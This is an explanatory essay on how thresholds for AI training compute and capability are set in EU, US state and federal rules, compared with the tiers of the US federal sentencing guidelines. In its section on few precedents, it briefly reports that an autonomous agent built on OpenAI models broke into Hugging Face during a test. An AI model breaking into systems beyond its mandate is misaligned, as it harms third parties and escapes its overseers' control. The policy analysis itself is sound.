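# Setting tiered thresholds for AI compute and capability when precedents are few

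## What tiered thresholds are and where they are used

In AI regulation, a threshold is a line above which extra requirements apply to a model or the company that builds it. A tiered scheme has several thresholds, with heavier requirements at each. Income tax has long worked this way, but governments and companies have written nearly all the AI versions since 2023, for systems whose worst effects nobody has yet seen. People still dispute where to set the thresholds and what to measure.

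### The basic terms

Training a large AI model involves adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, as the model processes huge amounts of text and other data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. For a language model, a common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments of training data therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

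A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which duties apply. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the usual American one is 10^26, ten times higher. The model just described falls between the two.

A *capability threshold* is defined by something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help. Developers and governments usually use tests to judge whether a model has reached it. Two models with the same training compute can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

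A *tier* is the band between two thresholds, with its own duties. In California, a developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP is in the lower tier if it earns $400 million a year and in the upper tier if it earns $600 million.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk a rule is meant to address, as a minimum driving age stands in for good judgement. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a proxy. The operations are harmless in themselves, but legislators count them because bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage, and because a developer can estimate the total before the model exists. A test score is a closer proxy, but still an indirect measure, because a model that breaks into a practice network has not caused real harm.

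### The lines now in use or proposed

The EU threshold is the lowest of the compute thresholds and the least absolute. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*, puts a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes of any model above 10^25 FLOP. Compute is only a proxy for capability, and when it misclassifies a model below the threshold, the European Commission can place that model in the class by its own decision. A model below the threshold can therefore still face the heavier duties.

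The EU has not settled whether 10^25 is still the right number. The Commission made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems such as recruitment software. It left the duties for the largest general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can fine the providers from 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The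 EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

In the United States, the states legislated first. California's act, which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier developer". A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York enacted its own law in December 2025, and Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. A Mondaq briefing on the Illinois act lists the 10^26 threshold for all three states and the $500 million threshold for California and Illinois. The final version of New York's act has the same revenue threshold.

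The fullest example of tiers is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes its three tiers as cumulative, so each carries the duties of those below it. A developer enters the first tier by training a model above 10^26 operations. A "large" developer has also, over the preceding 36 months, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines training compute as the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A model can therefore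 finish its first run below the threshold and cross it during later training.

The spending test was a late change. Seven weeks earlier, the same two sponsors had released a discussion draft that used the states' combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to a Mondaq note on the draft. The two versions classify some companies differently. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion on models and sold only $60 million of services in three years would be a large developer under the House bill but not under California's act.

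The upper tiers in American law mix two questions, how much harm a model might do and how much compliance its developer can afford. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, argued that not every developer should face the same regulation and that smaller firms should spend their time building, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is a reasonable argument about cost, but a dangerous model is no safer because its developer has less money. A reviewer should therefore consider risk and cost separately.

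The FRONTIER Act has not passed and may still change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. She published an outline on 19 November, but the new bill text was still not out a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The reported changes concern state law, incident reporting and audits, not where the thresholds are set.

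The federal executive branch based its threshold on capability instead of compute. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed officials to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals-intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building meets that threshold, and may give it access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize a licensing scheme. The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was final but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics, as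 Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Developers also set their own capability thresholds, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High for a model that could make known routes to severe harm easier and Critical for one that could open new routes. Google DeepMind has a similar set of "critical capability levels". These thresholds began as voluntary promises, but legislation now builds on them. Under the House bill, as under the California act, a large developer would have to publish the risk thresholds it uses. Often, then, the legislature's compute threshold determines which companies are covered, and those companies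 use their own capability thresholds to identify dangerous models.

| Rule | What it measures | Where the lines are | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute, or a Commission decision about capability | 10^25 FLOP | In force; Commission power to fine since 2 August 2026; calls to update the figure unresolved in April |
| California act | Training compute, then revenue | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
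| New York act | Training compute, then revenue | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million a year | Enacted December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois act | Training compute, then revenue | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million a year | Signed 6 July 2026; published frameworks and outside audits due from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training compute, then revenue and AI spending over 36 months | 10^26 FLOP; above $50 million and at least $1 billion; above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Not passed; Trahan reworking it in November |
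| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability, in classified tests | Secret; the NSA director sets the line | Voluntary; final in August, unpublished on 10 September |
| Developers' own frameworks | Capability, mostly in the developer's tests | Named levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical | In use; each developer can revise its own |

The figure 10^26 appears often in this table. It also appeared in a Utah bill that died in the state senate this year, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts, and in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded. These half a dozen texts are not independent estimates of where danger begins, because drafters in this field plainly read one another's work. California's act, for example, was a model for Illinois's, as Mondaq notes.

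### Few harms and disputed proxies

One difficulty with all of these rules is the shortage of precedents. The House bill concerns "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An insurer pricing such an event would look up past claims, but there are next to none. Mondaq put the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at "only a handful" in mid-2026, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With so few models, one would expect a clean record if the risk were negligible, but also if it were serious and the models had not been around for long.

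The incidents that have occurred are hard to learn from. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill may not apply to the Hugging Face breach, the best-known precedent, because it would cover only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

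The other difficulty is that people disagree about whether the proxies track risk. Lieu and Moran's bill, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act and aimed at some of the same companies, uses dollars instead of operations. It would cover a system if its training cost more than $100 million at American cloud-computing prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, developers can do more training without crossing a fixed dollar threshold, and more developers can afford enough training to cross a fixed threshold in operations.

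The European argument is about whether the threshold is out of date. Bertuzzi describes the 10^25 threshold as a product of 2023 that tens of models were about to cross. If models that were at the frontier in 2023 are now ordinary, the threshold is too low. But engineers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so the threshold can also look too high, because a dangerous model might fall below it. These complaints can both be true. The problem would then lie more in using compute as a proxy than in the number chosen, and changing the number would resolve only one of the complaints.

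A capability threshold avoids some of this trouble but leads to disputes over the tests. If the benchmark is classified, the public cannot dispute the tests, because outsiders don't know the questions or the pass mark.

### The federal sentencing guidelines

Long before AI, judges and legislators also had to turn contested judgements about seriousness into numbers. In 1984 Congress created the United States Sentencing Commission to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes, and they took effect in 1987. The core of the guidelines is a table. Its rows are offence levels from 1 to 43, which measure the seriousness of the crime. Its columns are six criminal-history categories, from I for a clean or nearly clean record to VI for the longest. The judge finds the *guideline range*, a span of months in prison, where the row and column meet.

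| Offence level | Category I | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6–12 | 10–16 | 24–30 |
| 20 | 33–41 | 41–51 | 70–87 |
| 30 | 97–121 | 121–151 | 168–210 |
| 43 | life | life | life |

Robbery, for instance, starts at level 20. With no adjustments, a first offender faces 33 to 41 months and a robber in Category VI faces 70 to 87.

The federal sentencing guidelines are a useful comparison for AI because an expert body set their tiers, as AI regulators are now trying to do, and because the tiers' legal force later changed. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, but most of the tiers stayed the same. Researchers can therefore compare the effects of largely the same tiers when they were mandatory and after they became advisory, which no AI threshold yet allows.

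The comparison with sentencing guidelines is an analogy, not settled doctrine, and it has weak points. The Commission could study thousands of past sentences, while those who set AI thresholds have few precedents. Judges punish crimes that have already happened, but an AI threshold is meant to prevent a harm that has not. The guidelines also direct judges, who have no stake in the result, whereas most AI thresholds direct companies that have a great deal at stake.

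### Three degrees of binding force

Thresholds differ in how firmly they bind. A *mandatory* threshold is one that people must follow unless the law itself allows an exception. California's 10^26 line is mandatory because a developer cannot leave the class of frontier developers by arguing that its model is harmless. A *presumptive* threshold applies unless someone shows, with reasons, that it should not apply in a particular case. The European line is presumptive because the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP may try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. An *advisory* threshold is one that a decision-maker must or may consider but need not follow. Federal sentencing guidelines have been advisory since 2005. A judge must work out the guideline range and consider it, but may sentence outside it.

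The White House framework does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It is closest to advisory, but developers can decline to take part in the testing, whereas a judge must at least consult the sentencing table.

The labels are also less precise than they seem. Even in their "mandatory" years, the guidelines allowed *departures*, which were sentences outside the range on stated grounds. A judge could depart when a case had some feature that the Commission had not adequately considered, or when the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had given substantial help in investigating someone else. A mandatory rule with a wide enough exception works much like a presumption, and finding out how wide the exception is requires looking at both the rule's text and how judges applied it.

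## How the sentencing guidelines set their tiers

The sentencing table contains 258 ranges, one for each pairing of an offence level with a criminal-history category. The seven members of the first Sentencing Commission had to fill in those ranges and then assign each federal crime an offence level. They began work in October 1985 and sent their guidelines to Congress on 13 April 1987.

The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created the Commission, had already settled some of the choices. Congress passed it mainly because judges were giving very different sentences to similar people for similar crimes, so it kept the ranges narrow. The top of a range could exceed the bottom by no more than 25 per cent or six months, whichever was greater.

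Congress also wanted more serious crimes to get longer sentences, which conflicted with the goal of uniformity. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Supplementary Report on the Initial Sentencing Guidelines and Policy Statements* (1987) gives the example of a two-year sentence for every offender, which would be uniform but plainly unjust. The commissioners first tried to put a number on every factor a judge might consider, but their early drafts were extremely complex and often produced illogical sentences. One reason is that harms do not simply add up. Destroying $100 worth of property matters a good deal when the crime is vandalism and much less when the crime is rape.

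The Sentencing Commission settled on a limited list of factors, keeping only those that changed the sentence by at least 12 per cent, roughly the value of one level. Six levels therefore about double the sentence, since 1.12 to the sixth power is close to 2.

### The study of past sentences

The Commission started from judges' existing sentencing practice to decide where each crime belonged. The administrative office of the federal courts had a computer file covering every felony and serious misdemeanour conviction since mid-1983. The file left out some facts that judges relied on, and it did not show how long anyone had spent in prison. Time served could be much shorter than the sentence, because parole officials often released prisoners early.

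The Commission therefore sampled 11,000 defendants from the year ending in September 1985 and asked the courts' probation division to complete a longer form on each. It got 10,500 back, each with the report that a probation officer had written for the sentencing judge. The Bureau of Prisons supplied the time each of these defendants had served or its best estimate of the release date.

The staff then asked how long a first offender convicted at trial would typically serve. They chose that case as the baseline because the guidelines deal with criminal records and guilty pleas separately. Very few of the 40,000 people convicted in 1985 matched it, so the staff estimated the baseline with a statistical model fitted to the wider group. They also divided prison terms of more than a year by 0.85, because prisoners under the new system would earn time off for good behaviour. Finally, they converted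 each average into the nearest offence level.

For a first offender who robbed a bank of $5,000, the model gave about level 21, or 37 to 46 months. Carrying a weapon added three or four levels, and pleading guilty took off about as many.

For first offenders who embezzled the same $5,000 from a bank, the average sentence corresponded to about level 9, or four to ten months. But that average included only the third of them whom judges sent to prison. Across all such offenders, the average was two or three months. The same records could therefore support quite different tiers, depending on whether the drafters counted people who got no prison time.

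The model also combined the decisions of judges who disagreed with one another. One judge might give a drug user a lighter sentence, another might give a harsher one to prevent a relapse into crime, and a third might ignore drug use. The U.S. Sentencing Commission acknowledged that the composite matched no single judge's reasoning. The reform was meant to replace that spread of sentences with a narrow range around the average, so the Commission expected fewer very lenient and very harsh sentences.

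Starting from past sentences also let the commissioners avoid a philosophical argument. Some people urged them to punish according to blame and harm, others according to what would best prevent crime. The first group could not say exactly how many months a robbery deserved, and the second lacked the data to show how many months were needed to prevent more robberies. Both could accept distinctions that judges and legislators had drawn over many years. Stephen Breyer, then a member of the Commission, counted this reliance on typical past sentences among the compromises behind the guidelines in *The Federal Sentencing Guidelines and the Key Compromises Upon Which They Rest* (1988).

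The averages came from records of how long people served, which cannot show whether the terms were fair or prevented any crime. If judges had been too harsh on some group, guidelines based on the averages would be too harsh on that group as well.

The averages did help with planning. Because the commissioners knew roughly what current sentences were, they could estimate while drafting how each proposed change would affect the prison population.

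### Where the Commission left the averages

The commissioners departed from past sentencing practice when they could find no good reason for that practice. Sentences had been considerably lower for robbing a person than for robbing a bank, even after the staff adjusted for other differences. The Commission found no persuasive justification for this gap and made little distinction between the two crimes. It also raised sentences substantially for murder, aggravated assault and rape, where it thought the averages were too low.

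In other places the data were insufficient, and the drafters reasoned by analogy. In the robbery cases, judges gave longer sentences when a victim was hurt, but the analysis did not separate minor injuries from serious ones, so the drafters borrowed a scale of injury from the assault guideline. For extortion, the figures on some factors were inconclusive, so they used the factors from the robbery guideline. For firearms offences, the statistics explained very little, so the staff went back to reading individual case reports and talking to probation officers and lawyers.

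The U.S. Sentencing Commission's biggest deliberate departure from past practice concerned white-collar crime. Judges had punished embezzlement, fraud and tax evasion much more lightly than ordinary theft, even when the crimes were substantially equivalent. The Commission decided to treat them alike. It lowered sentences for theft slightly and raised the others to match, citing signs in the legislative record that Congress wanted white-collar criminals to serve more time. Sentencing statistics could show the disparity but not whether it was justified, and the Commission openly called its choice a policy decision.

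### The table for financial loss

Section 2B1.1 of the guidelines, which covers theft, fraud and property damage, still reflects that decision. The judge starts with a base level and adds levels according to the amount lost. The base level is 7 for a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years or more, such as wire fraud, and 6 for most others. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2005) has the same rule, with the first increase at $5,000. By 2015 the Commission had raised that threshold to $6,500, and its latest table sets it at $9,000.

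Under the 2015 figures, a first offender convicted of wire fraud, with no other adjustments, starts at a base level of 7. If the victims lost exactly $550,000, the table adds 12 levels, and the range at level 19 is 30 to 37 months in prison. If they lost one dollar more, the table adds 14 levels, and the range at level 21 is 37 to 46 months. This is a *cliff*, a large change in consequences caused by a small change in the measured quantity.

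The Commission foresaw the problem in 1987 and made the ranges overlap so that small differences in loss, or disputes about it, would matter less. Ranges two levels apart share at least one possible sentence, which is 37 months in this example. A judge who thinks the extra dollar is meaningless can impose 37 months whether the loss is just above or just below the threshold.

This reduces the jump between tiers but doesn't remove it. A judge who usually sentences at the bottom of the range would give 30 months just below the threshold and 37 just above it. One-level steps would reduce the jump further, because level 20 carries 33 to 41 months and so shares every sentence from 33 to 37 months with level 19. The original fraud table mostly rose one level at a time, but in 2001 the Commission switched to steps of two, partly to cut down on arguments over the exact loss. The table then had fewer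 thresholds to dispute, and crossing each one raised the sentencing range by more.

Because the ranges are now only advisory, a judge can also impose a sentence outside them. *United States v. Moon Seals* (Tymkovich, 2026) describes a recent case in which a man had threatened members of Congress. His offence level of 20 and clean record gave a range of 33 to 41 months, but the prosecutors, the probation office and the defendant all asked for probation, and the trial judge reluctantly agreed.

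The dollar figures have now changed again. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised them for inflation, with an effective date of 1 November 2026. Such amendments take effect unless Congress acts to stop them. The line at $550,000 moves to $750,000, which changes the result for some offenders and leaves others where they were:

| Loss | Range on the 2015 figures | Range on the 2026 figures |
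|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 30–37 months | 30–37 months |
| $600,000 | 37–46 months | 30–37 months |
| $800,000 | 37–46 months | 37–46 months |

*First offender, base level 7, no other adjustments.*

The Commission multiplied each figure by 1.36, the rise in consumer prices from 2014 to 2025, and rounded the result. Rounding made the increases uneven. The $1.5 million line rose by a third, to $2 million, while the $9.5 million line rose by 58 per cent, to $15 million. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Data Briefing Video Transcript* (2026), staff estimated that the proposed adjustment would have lowered the offence level for 37 per cent of the people sentenced under this guideline in fiscal 2024. Inflation since 2014 had raised the offence level for those people without anyone deciding to raise it.

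In the loss table, prison time rises much more slowly than the dollar loss. On the 2026 figures, a loss above $200,000 adds 10 levels and a loss above $2 million adds 16, so ten times the loss adds six levels, which roughly doubles the sentence. This follows a common intuition that the second million stolen is less shocking than the first. But the rate of increase is a choice that sentencing data can't prove correct.

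The highest tiers of the table have hardly any data behind them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed Amendments on Economic Crimes Guidelines* (2026) gives fiscal 2024 figures for about 4,950 people. Of these, 679 fell in the tier that began at $550,000, nine in the tier above $150 million, four in the next, and three in the highest, above $550 million. Each of the top three tiers still adds two levels to the one below, as the crowded tiers do. An average of three cases would be unreliable, so the top of the table has to rest on the pattern lower down and on a judgement that the pattern should continue.

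Someone drafting AI thresholds would face the same problem with an upper tier that only one or two models have reached. The sentencing table at least has hundreds of cases in its middle tiers from which to extrapolate to the upper ones.

The Commission also considered cutting the loss table from sixteen tiers to eight this year but did not vote on the idea, according to Mondaq's *The Inflation Adjustment* (2026). Other tables are already much coarser. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the table for smuggling people into the country has only three tiers, adding three levels for 6 to 24 people, six for 25 to 99, and nine for 100 or more.

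### Drug weights and the 100-to-1 ratio

For drugs, a statute overrode the averages. While the Commission was still drafting, Congress passed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986, which set mandatory minimum sentences based on the drug's weight. A dealer with 500 grams of powder cocaine faced at least five years in prison, and a dealer with 5 kilograms at least ten. For crack, a smokable form of cocaine made from the powder, the same minimums began at 5 grams and 50 grams, so one gram of crack counted as much as 100 grams of powder.

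Crack was still fairly new, and public alarm about it was intense. Members of Congress believed that it was more addictive than powder, more closely tied to violence and more harmful to users and unborn children. Those beliefs explain why they wanted a lower threshold for crack, but not why they chose a ratio of 100 to 1 when earlier bills had used 20 to 1 and 50 to 1.

The Act set only two weights for each drug, but the Commission needed a level for every weight. It put the five-year weights at level 26, which now means 63 to 78 months for a first offender, and the ten-year weights at level 32, which now means 121 to 151 months. Then it extended the scale up and down at the same 100-to-1 ratio. By 2007 the crack scale ran from level 12, for less than a quarter of a gram, to level 38, for 1.5 kilograms or more.

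The U.S. Sentencing Commission relied little on the study of past sentences when it set these tiers. It reported in 1987 that drug sentences under the guidelines would be much higher than those at the time, because clear instructions from Congress had essentially replaced its own analysis. Some details still followed past practice, such as the extra levels for a dealer with a weapon.

The Supreme Court took up the crack tiers in *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007). Derrick Kimbrough had pleaded guilty in Virginia to dealing in crack and powder cocaine and to a related gun offence. His guideline range was 228 to 270 months, but would have been 97 to 106 months if all of his cocaine had been powder. The trial judge thought the crack range far too high and gave him 180 months, the shortest sentence the statutes allowed. An appeals court set it aside because the judge had disagreed with the 100-to-1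 ratio, but the Supreme Court sided with the judge, 7–2.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the Commission's guidelines normally deserved respect because it studied past sentences and had the expertise to revise the guidelines as evidence came in. For crack, however, it had taken the weights from the 1986 Act without considering "empirical data and national experience". A judge could therefore decide that the ratio produced too long a sentence, even in an ordinary case.

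The Commission itself had come to a similar view by 2002, when it told Congress that later research did not support the assumptions behind the ratio. It also objected that a street dealer in crack could get a longer sentence than the wholesaler who had supplied the powder. Congress eventually reduced the ratio.

The original tiers have a reasonable defence. Congress answers to voters, and nothing requires it to prove a number by experiment before writing it into law. When a danger is new, good data may not exist, and waiting for it also carries risk. The *Kimbrough* decision left Congress's own thresholds in force, so the trial judge could not have given Kimbrough less than 15 years, however strongly he objected to the ratio.

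The government argued that, by choosing 100 to 1, Congress had implicitly required the Commission and the courts to use that ratio at every weight. The Court disagreed, because Congress had set minimum and maximum sentences and had not said what judges should do between them. The ratio therefore had the authority of Congress only at the weights Congress had named, and the Commission had extrapolated it to the other weights without a study to support it.

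AI regulators could easily repeat this mistake. If a legislature sets one compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and tells an agency to create further tiers, the agency might place the next tier at 10^27 simply because that is ten times higher. The legislature's number may be a defensible political choice, but the agency would need its own reasons for the new one.

The Commission still takes drug tiers from statutes. Its 2026 amendments include penalties for fentanyl-related substances that follow the recent HALT Fentanyl Act. *US Sentencing Commission 2026 Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (Criminal Legal News, 2026) criticises the Commission for adopting those penalties without questioning them, and attributes them to legislative panic over synthetic drugs. That is an advocate's view, but it is close to the complaint about crack penalties that the Supreme Court upheld.

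### Crimes with few or no precedents

Some federal crimes are so rare that no average exists. Prosecutors seldom brought cases involving national defence, for example, so the Commission drafted those guidelines from the statutes and from anecdotal evidence about the few past cases. For other rare crimes, it relied on less detailed conviction records and on the guidelines that parole officials had used since the 1970s to decide when to release prisoners. Those parole guidelines were an older set of tiers that already reflected earlier judgements.

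For crimes with no guideline, the Commission wrote Section 2X5.1, which requires judges to use the guideline for the most similar offence. If no offence is similar enough, judges apply the general purposes of sentencing in the statute. This saves drafters from imagining every possible crime, but two judges may disagree about which offence is most similar. The rule works least well for new conduct, because good comparisons are hardest to find there.

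A separate guideline, section 2M6.1, covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sorts offenders mainly by what they intended. The base level is 42, or 30 years to life for a first offender, if the offender meant to injure the United States or to help a foreign country or terrorist organisation. Most other cases start at level 28, or 78 to 97 months for a first offender. A threat starts at level 20, or 33 to 41 months, if the offender did nothing that showed an intent or ability to carry it out. Deaths and injuries can add levels in the lower tiers, but the highest tier applies even if no one is hurt.

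Basing tiers on intent and ability makes sense for rare disasters, because a court can judge both without waiting for a disaster. Capability thresholds for AI work similarly, since a developer can test whether a model can help build a weapon before anyone tries to use it for that. Intent is harder to apply to AI, because the developer usually doesn't know who will use the model or why.

The terrorism adjustment, section 3A1.4, is much blunter. In 1994, Congress ordered the Commission to write one. It applies to any felony that involved, or was intended to promote, a federal crime of terrorism. The judge adds 12 levels, raises the total to 32 if it is still below that, and moves the offender to Category VI, the column for the longest criminal records.

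A first offender at level 10 would normally face 6 to 12 months, and one at level 20 would face 33 to 41 months. With the adjustment, both face 210 to 262 months, limited only by the statutory maximum for the crime, which is often much lower. The adjustment therefore removes distinctions among less serious offences that the rest of the guidelines draw in detail.

One can defend this by arguing that a small part in a terrorist plot may lead to mass murder, and that courts will see too few cases to measure the risk precisely. Using Category VI is harder to justify. The Commission created the criminal history categories mainly because a person's record helps predict future crimes. Placing a first offender in the top category assumes a high risk of reoffending without any record to support that prediction.

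The Commission chose not to set fine tiers for most environmental crimes by companies. In 1991 it added a chapter on sentencing companies and other organisations, with tables that turn an offence level into a fine, but it left most environmental crimes out of those tables. Judges set fines for those crimes under the general sentencing statutes instead. An advisory group drafted environmental guidelines for companies in 1993, but the Commission never adopted them. The Commission does set prison tiers for individual polluters, such as plant managers, with base levels and increases for things like a costly clean-up.

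A gap of this kind is better than a number with no basis, as long as someone still has the power to act in the cases it leaves open. Judges had that power over polluting companies, but an AI regulator with no authority below its lowest threshold would not have it.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission has since removed some of the tiers it wrote for rare events. Its 2026 amendments deleted 26 of the 298 factors that can raise or lower an offence level, because judges had not used any of them in the previous five fiscal years. Judges had used them rarely or never even over 25 years. The deleted factors include a five-level increase for a death during an aircraft hijacking and increases for injuries and disruption caused by tampering with a public water supply.

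Removing unused tiers makes the manual shorter, and judges still have other ways to sentence the crimes those tiers cover. If someone dies because of tampering with a water supply, for instance, the tampering guideline directs the judge to the murder guideline. But disuse is weak evidence against a tier meant for disasters. A rule about deaths in hijackings will go unused as long as hijackers kill nobody, and its usefulness depends on how a court would sentence a fatal hijacking without it.

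## Choosing between a numerical line and a judgement by stated factors

The Sentencing Commission could delete its unused tiers because judges still had other ways to reach a sentence. People drafting AI laws face a similar choice at the start. They can set a number in advance, such as 10^26 operations, or state a general test, such as "adequate" safeguards, and let an official apply it to each model. Lawyers call the number a rule, like a speed limit, and the general test a standard, like a ban on careless driving.

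### When a rule is worth its cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as mostly a matter of timing. Officials work out what the law demands before anyone acts if they write a rule, and afterwards, case by case, if they write a standard. A good rule takes a lot of work to write because the drafters have to study the problem first. A standard is easier to write, but applying it takes more work and money, since firms must pay for advice about what it means and officials must think through each case. A rule is therefore the better choice when officials will apply it often.

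Let R be the cost of writing the rule and S the cost of writing the standard. Let r be the cost of applying the rule to one case and s the cost of applying the standard to one case, including what the firm spends on advice. Over n cases, the rule costs R + nr and the standard costs S + ns. If s is larger than r, the rule is cheaper when

n > (R − S)/(s − r).

In an invented example, the rule costs $5 million to write and $100,000 per case to apply, while the standard costs $1 million to write and $400,000 per case to apply. The rule costs $4 million more to write but saves $300,000 per case, so it is cheaper in total from the fourteenth case onward ($4 million ÷ $300,000 ≈ 13.3).

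| Cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5.5 million | $3.0 million |
| 13 | $6.3 million | $6.2 million |
| 14 | $6.4 million | $6.6 million |
| 30 | $8.0 million | $13.0 million |
| 200 | $25.0 million | $81.0 million |

Federal sentencing is far past any such break-even point, with 40,000 convictions in 1985 alone. For crimes too rare to have their own guideline, the Sentencing Commission used something closer to a standard, section 2X5.1, under which judges apply the guideline for the most similar offence.

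AI is much nearer the break-even point. On the invented costs, a standard would be cheaper for the handful of models above 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, but a rule would be cheaper for the 30 or so projected for 2027. The rule saves money only if enough cases come up before its threshold goes out of date. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete as training methods improve. If drafters had to repeat the whole study every two years, they would need 14 cases in each period to justify the expense.

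Standards can also get cheaper with use, because once an official has decided several cases and published the reasons, the next firm can look them up. If that lowered the cost per case to $250,000 from the start, the rule would not be cheaper than the standard until the twenty-seventh case.

A rule can be more complex than a standard. The sentencing guidelines are rules with 258 ranges and hundreds of adjustments, while a standard can be a single word. Kaplow separates when officials settle the law's content from how detailed that content is.

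### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality includes only the cost of writing and applying the law, so it assumes that both forms give equally good answers. A number based on poor evidence can give the wrong answer in every case. Suppose its mistakes cost society $200,000 more per case, on average, than an official's mistakes would. The rule would then save only $100,000 per case, and it would not be cheaper overall until the forty-first case. If the difference were more than $300,000, the rule would never become cheaper, and its extra cost would grow with every case.

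For AI, that difference could easily be the largest item in the calculation. If a badly placed numerical threshold raised the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in 3,000 per model, the expected loss would be about $333,000 per model, which is more than the rule saves in administrative costs.

When the law passes, an official applying a standard has no better evidence than someone setting a numerical threshold. But by the tenth case, the official can use whatever evidence has come in since, while the threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

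But a standard gives firms less notice. A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, and Arnold and Bernardo point out that models often differ so much in compute that a company will usually know whether the law covers it. Under a standard, a company that has to guess what an official will consider "adequate" may spend too much or too little on safeguards. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires. This matters a great deal for laws meant to prevent a disaster, because a developer that learns only after release that its safeguards were inadequate may be too late to prevent the harm.

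Standards also give officials more room for favouritism and error. An official may go easier on a national champion or a likely future employer. The company usually knows more about its model than the official does and can choose which facts to stress. Companies lobby over numerical thresholds too, but the result is one public figure that also applies to their competitors.

### The factors in Annex XIII

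The EU AI Act uses a numerical line for models above 10^25 FLOP and a judgement for those below it. The European Commission can designate a model below the line only if it finds that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of high-impact models (Article 51, ai-act-law.eu). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The European Union's *Annex XIII* lists seven factors that the Commission must take into account. Three describe how the developer built the model: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute (or a substitute such as cost, time or energy use). Two concern what the model does: the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results in benchmarks and other evaluations, including those of its autonomy. The last two are its reach in the EU market and its number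 of registered end users. The market factor includes a numerical threshold, since the law presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

The annex gives no weights and no minimum number of factors. *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, which leaves the weighing to the European Commission.

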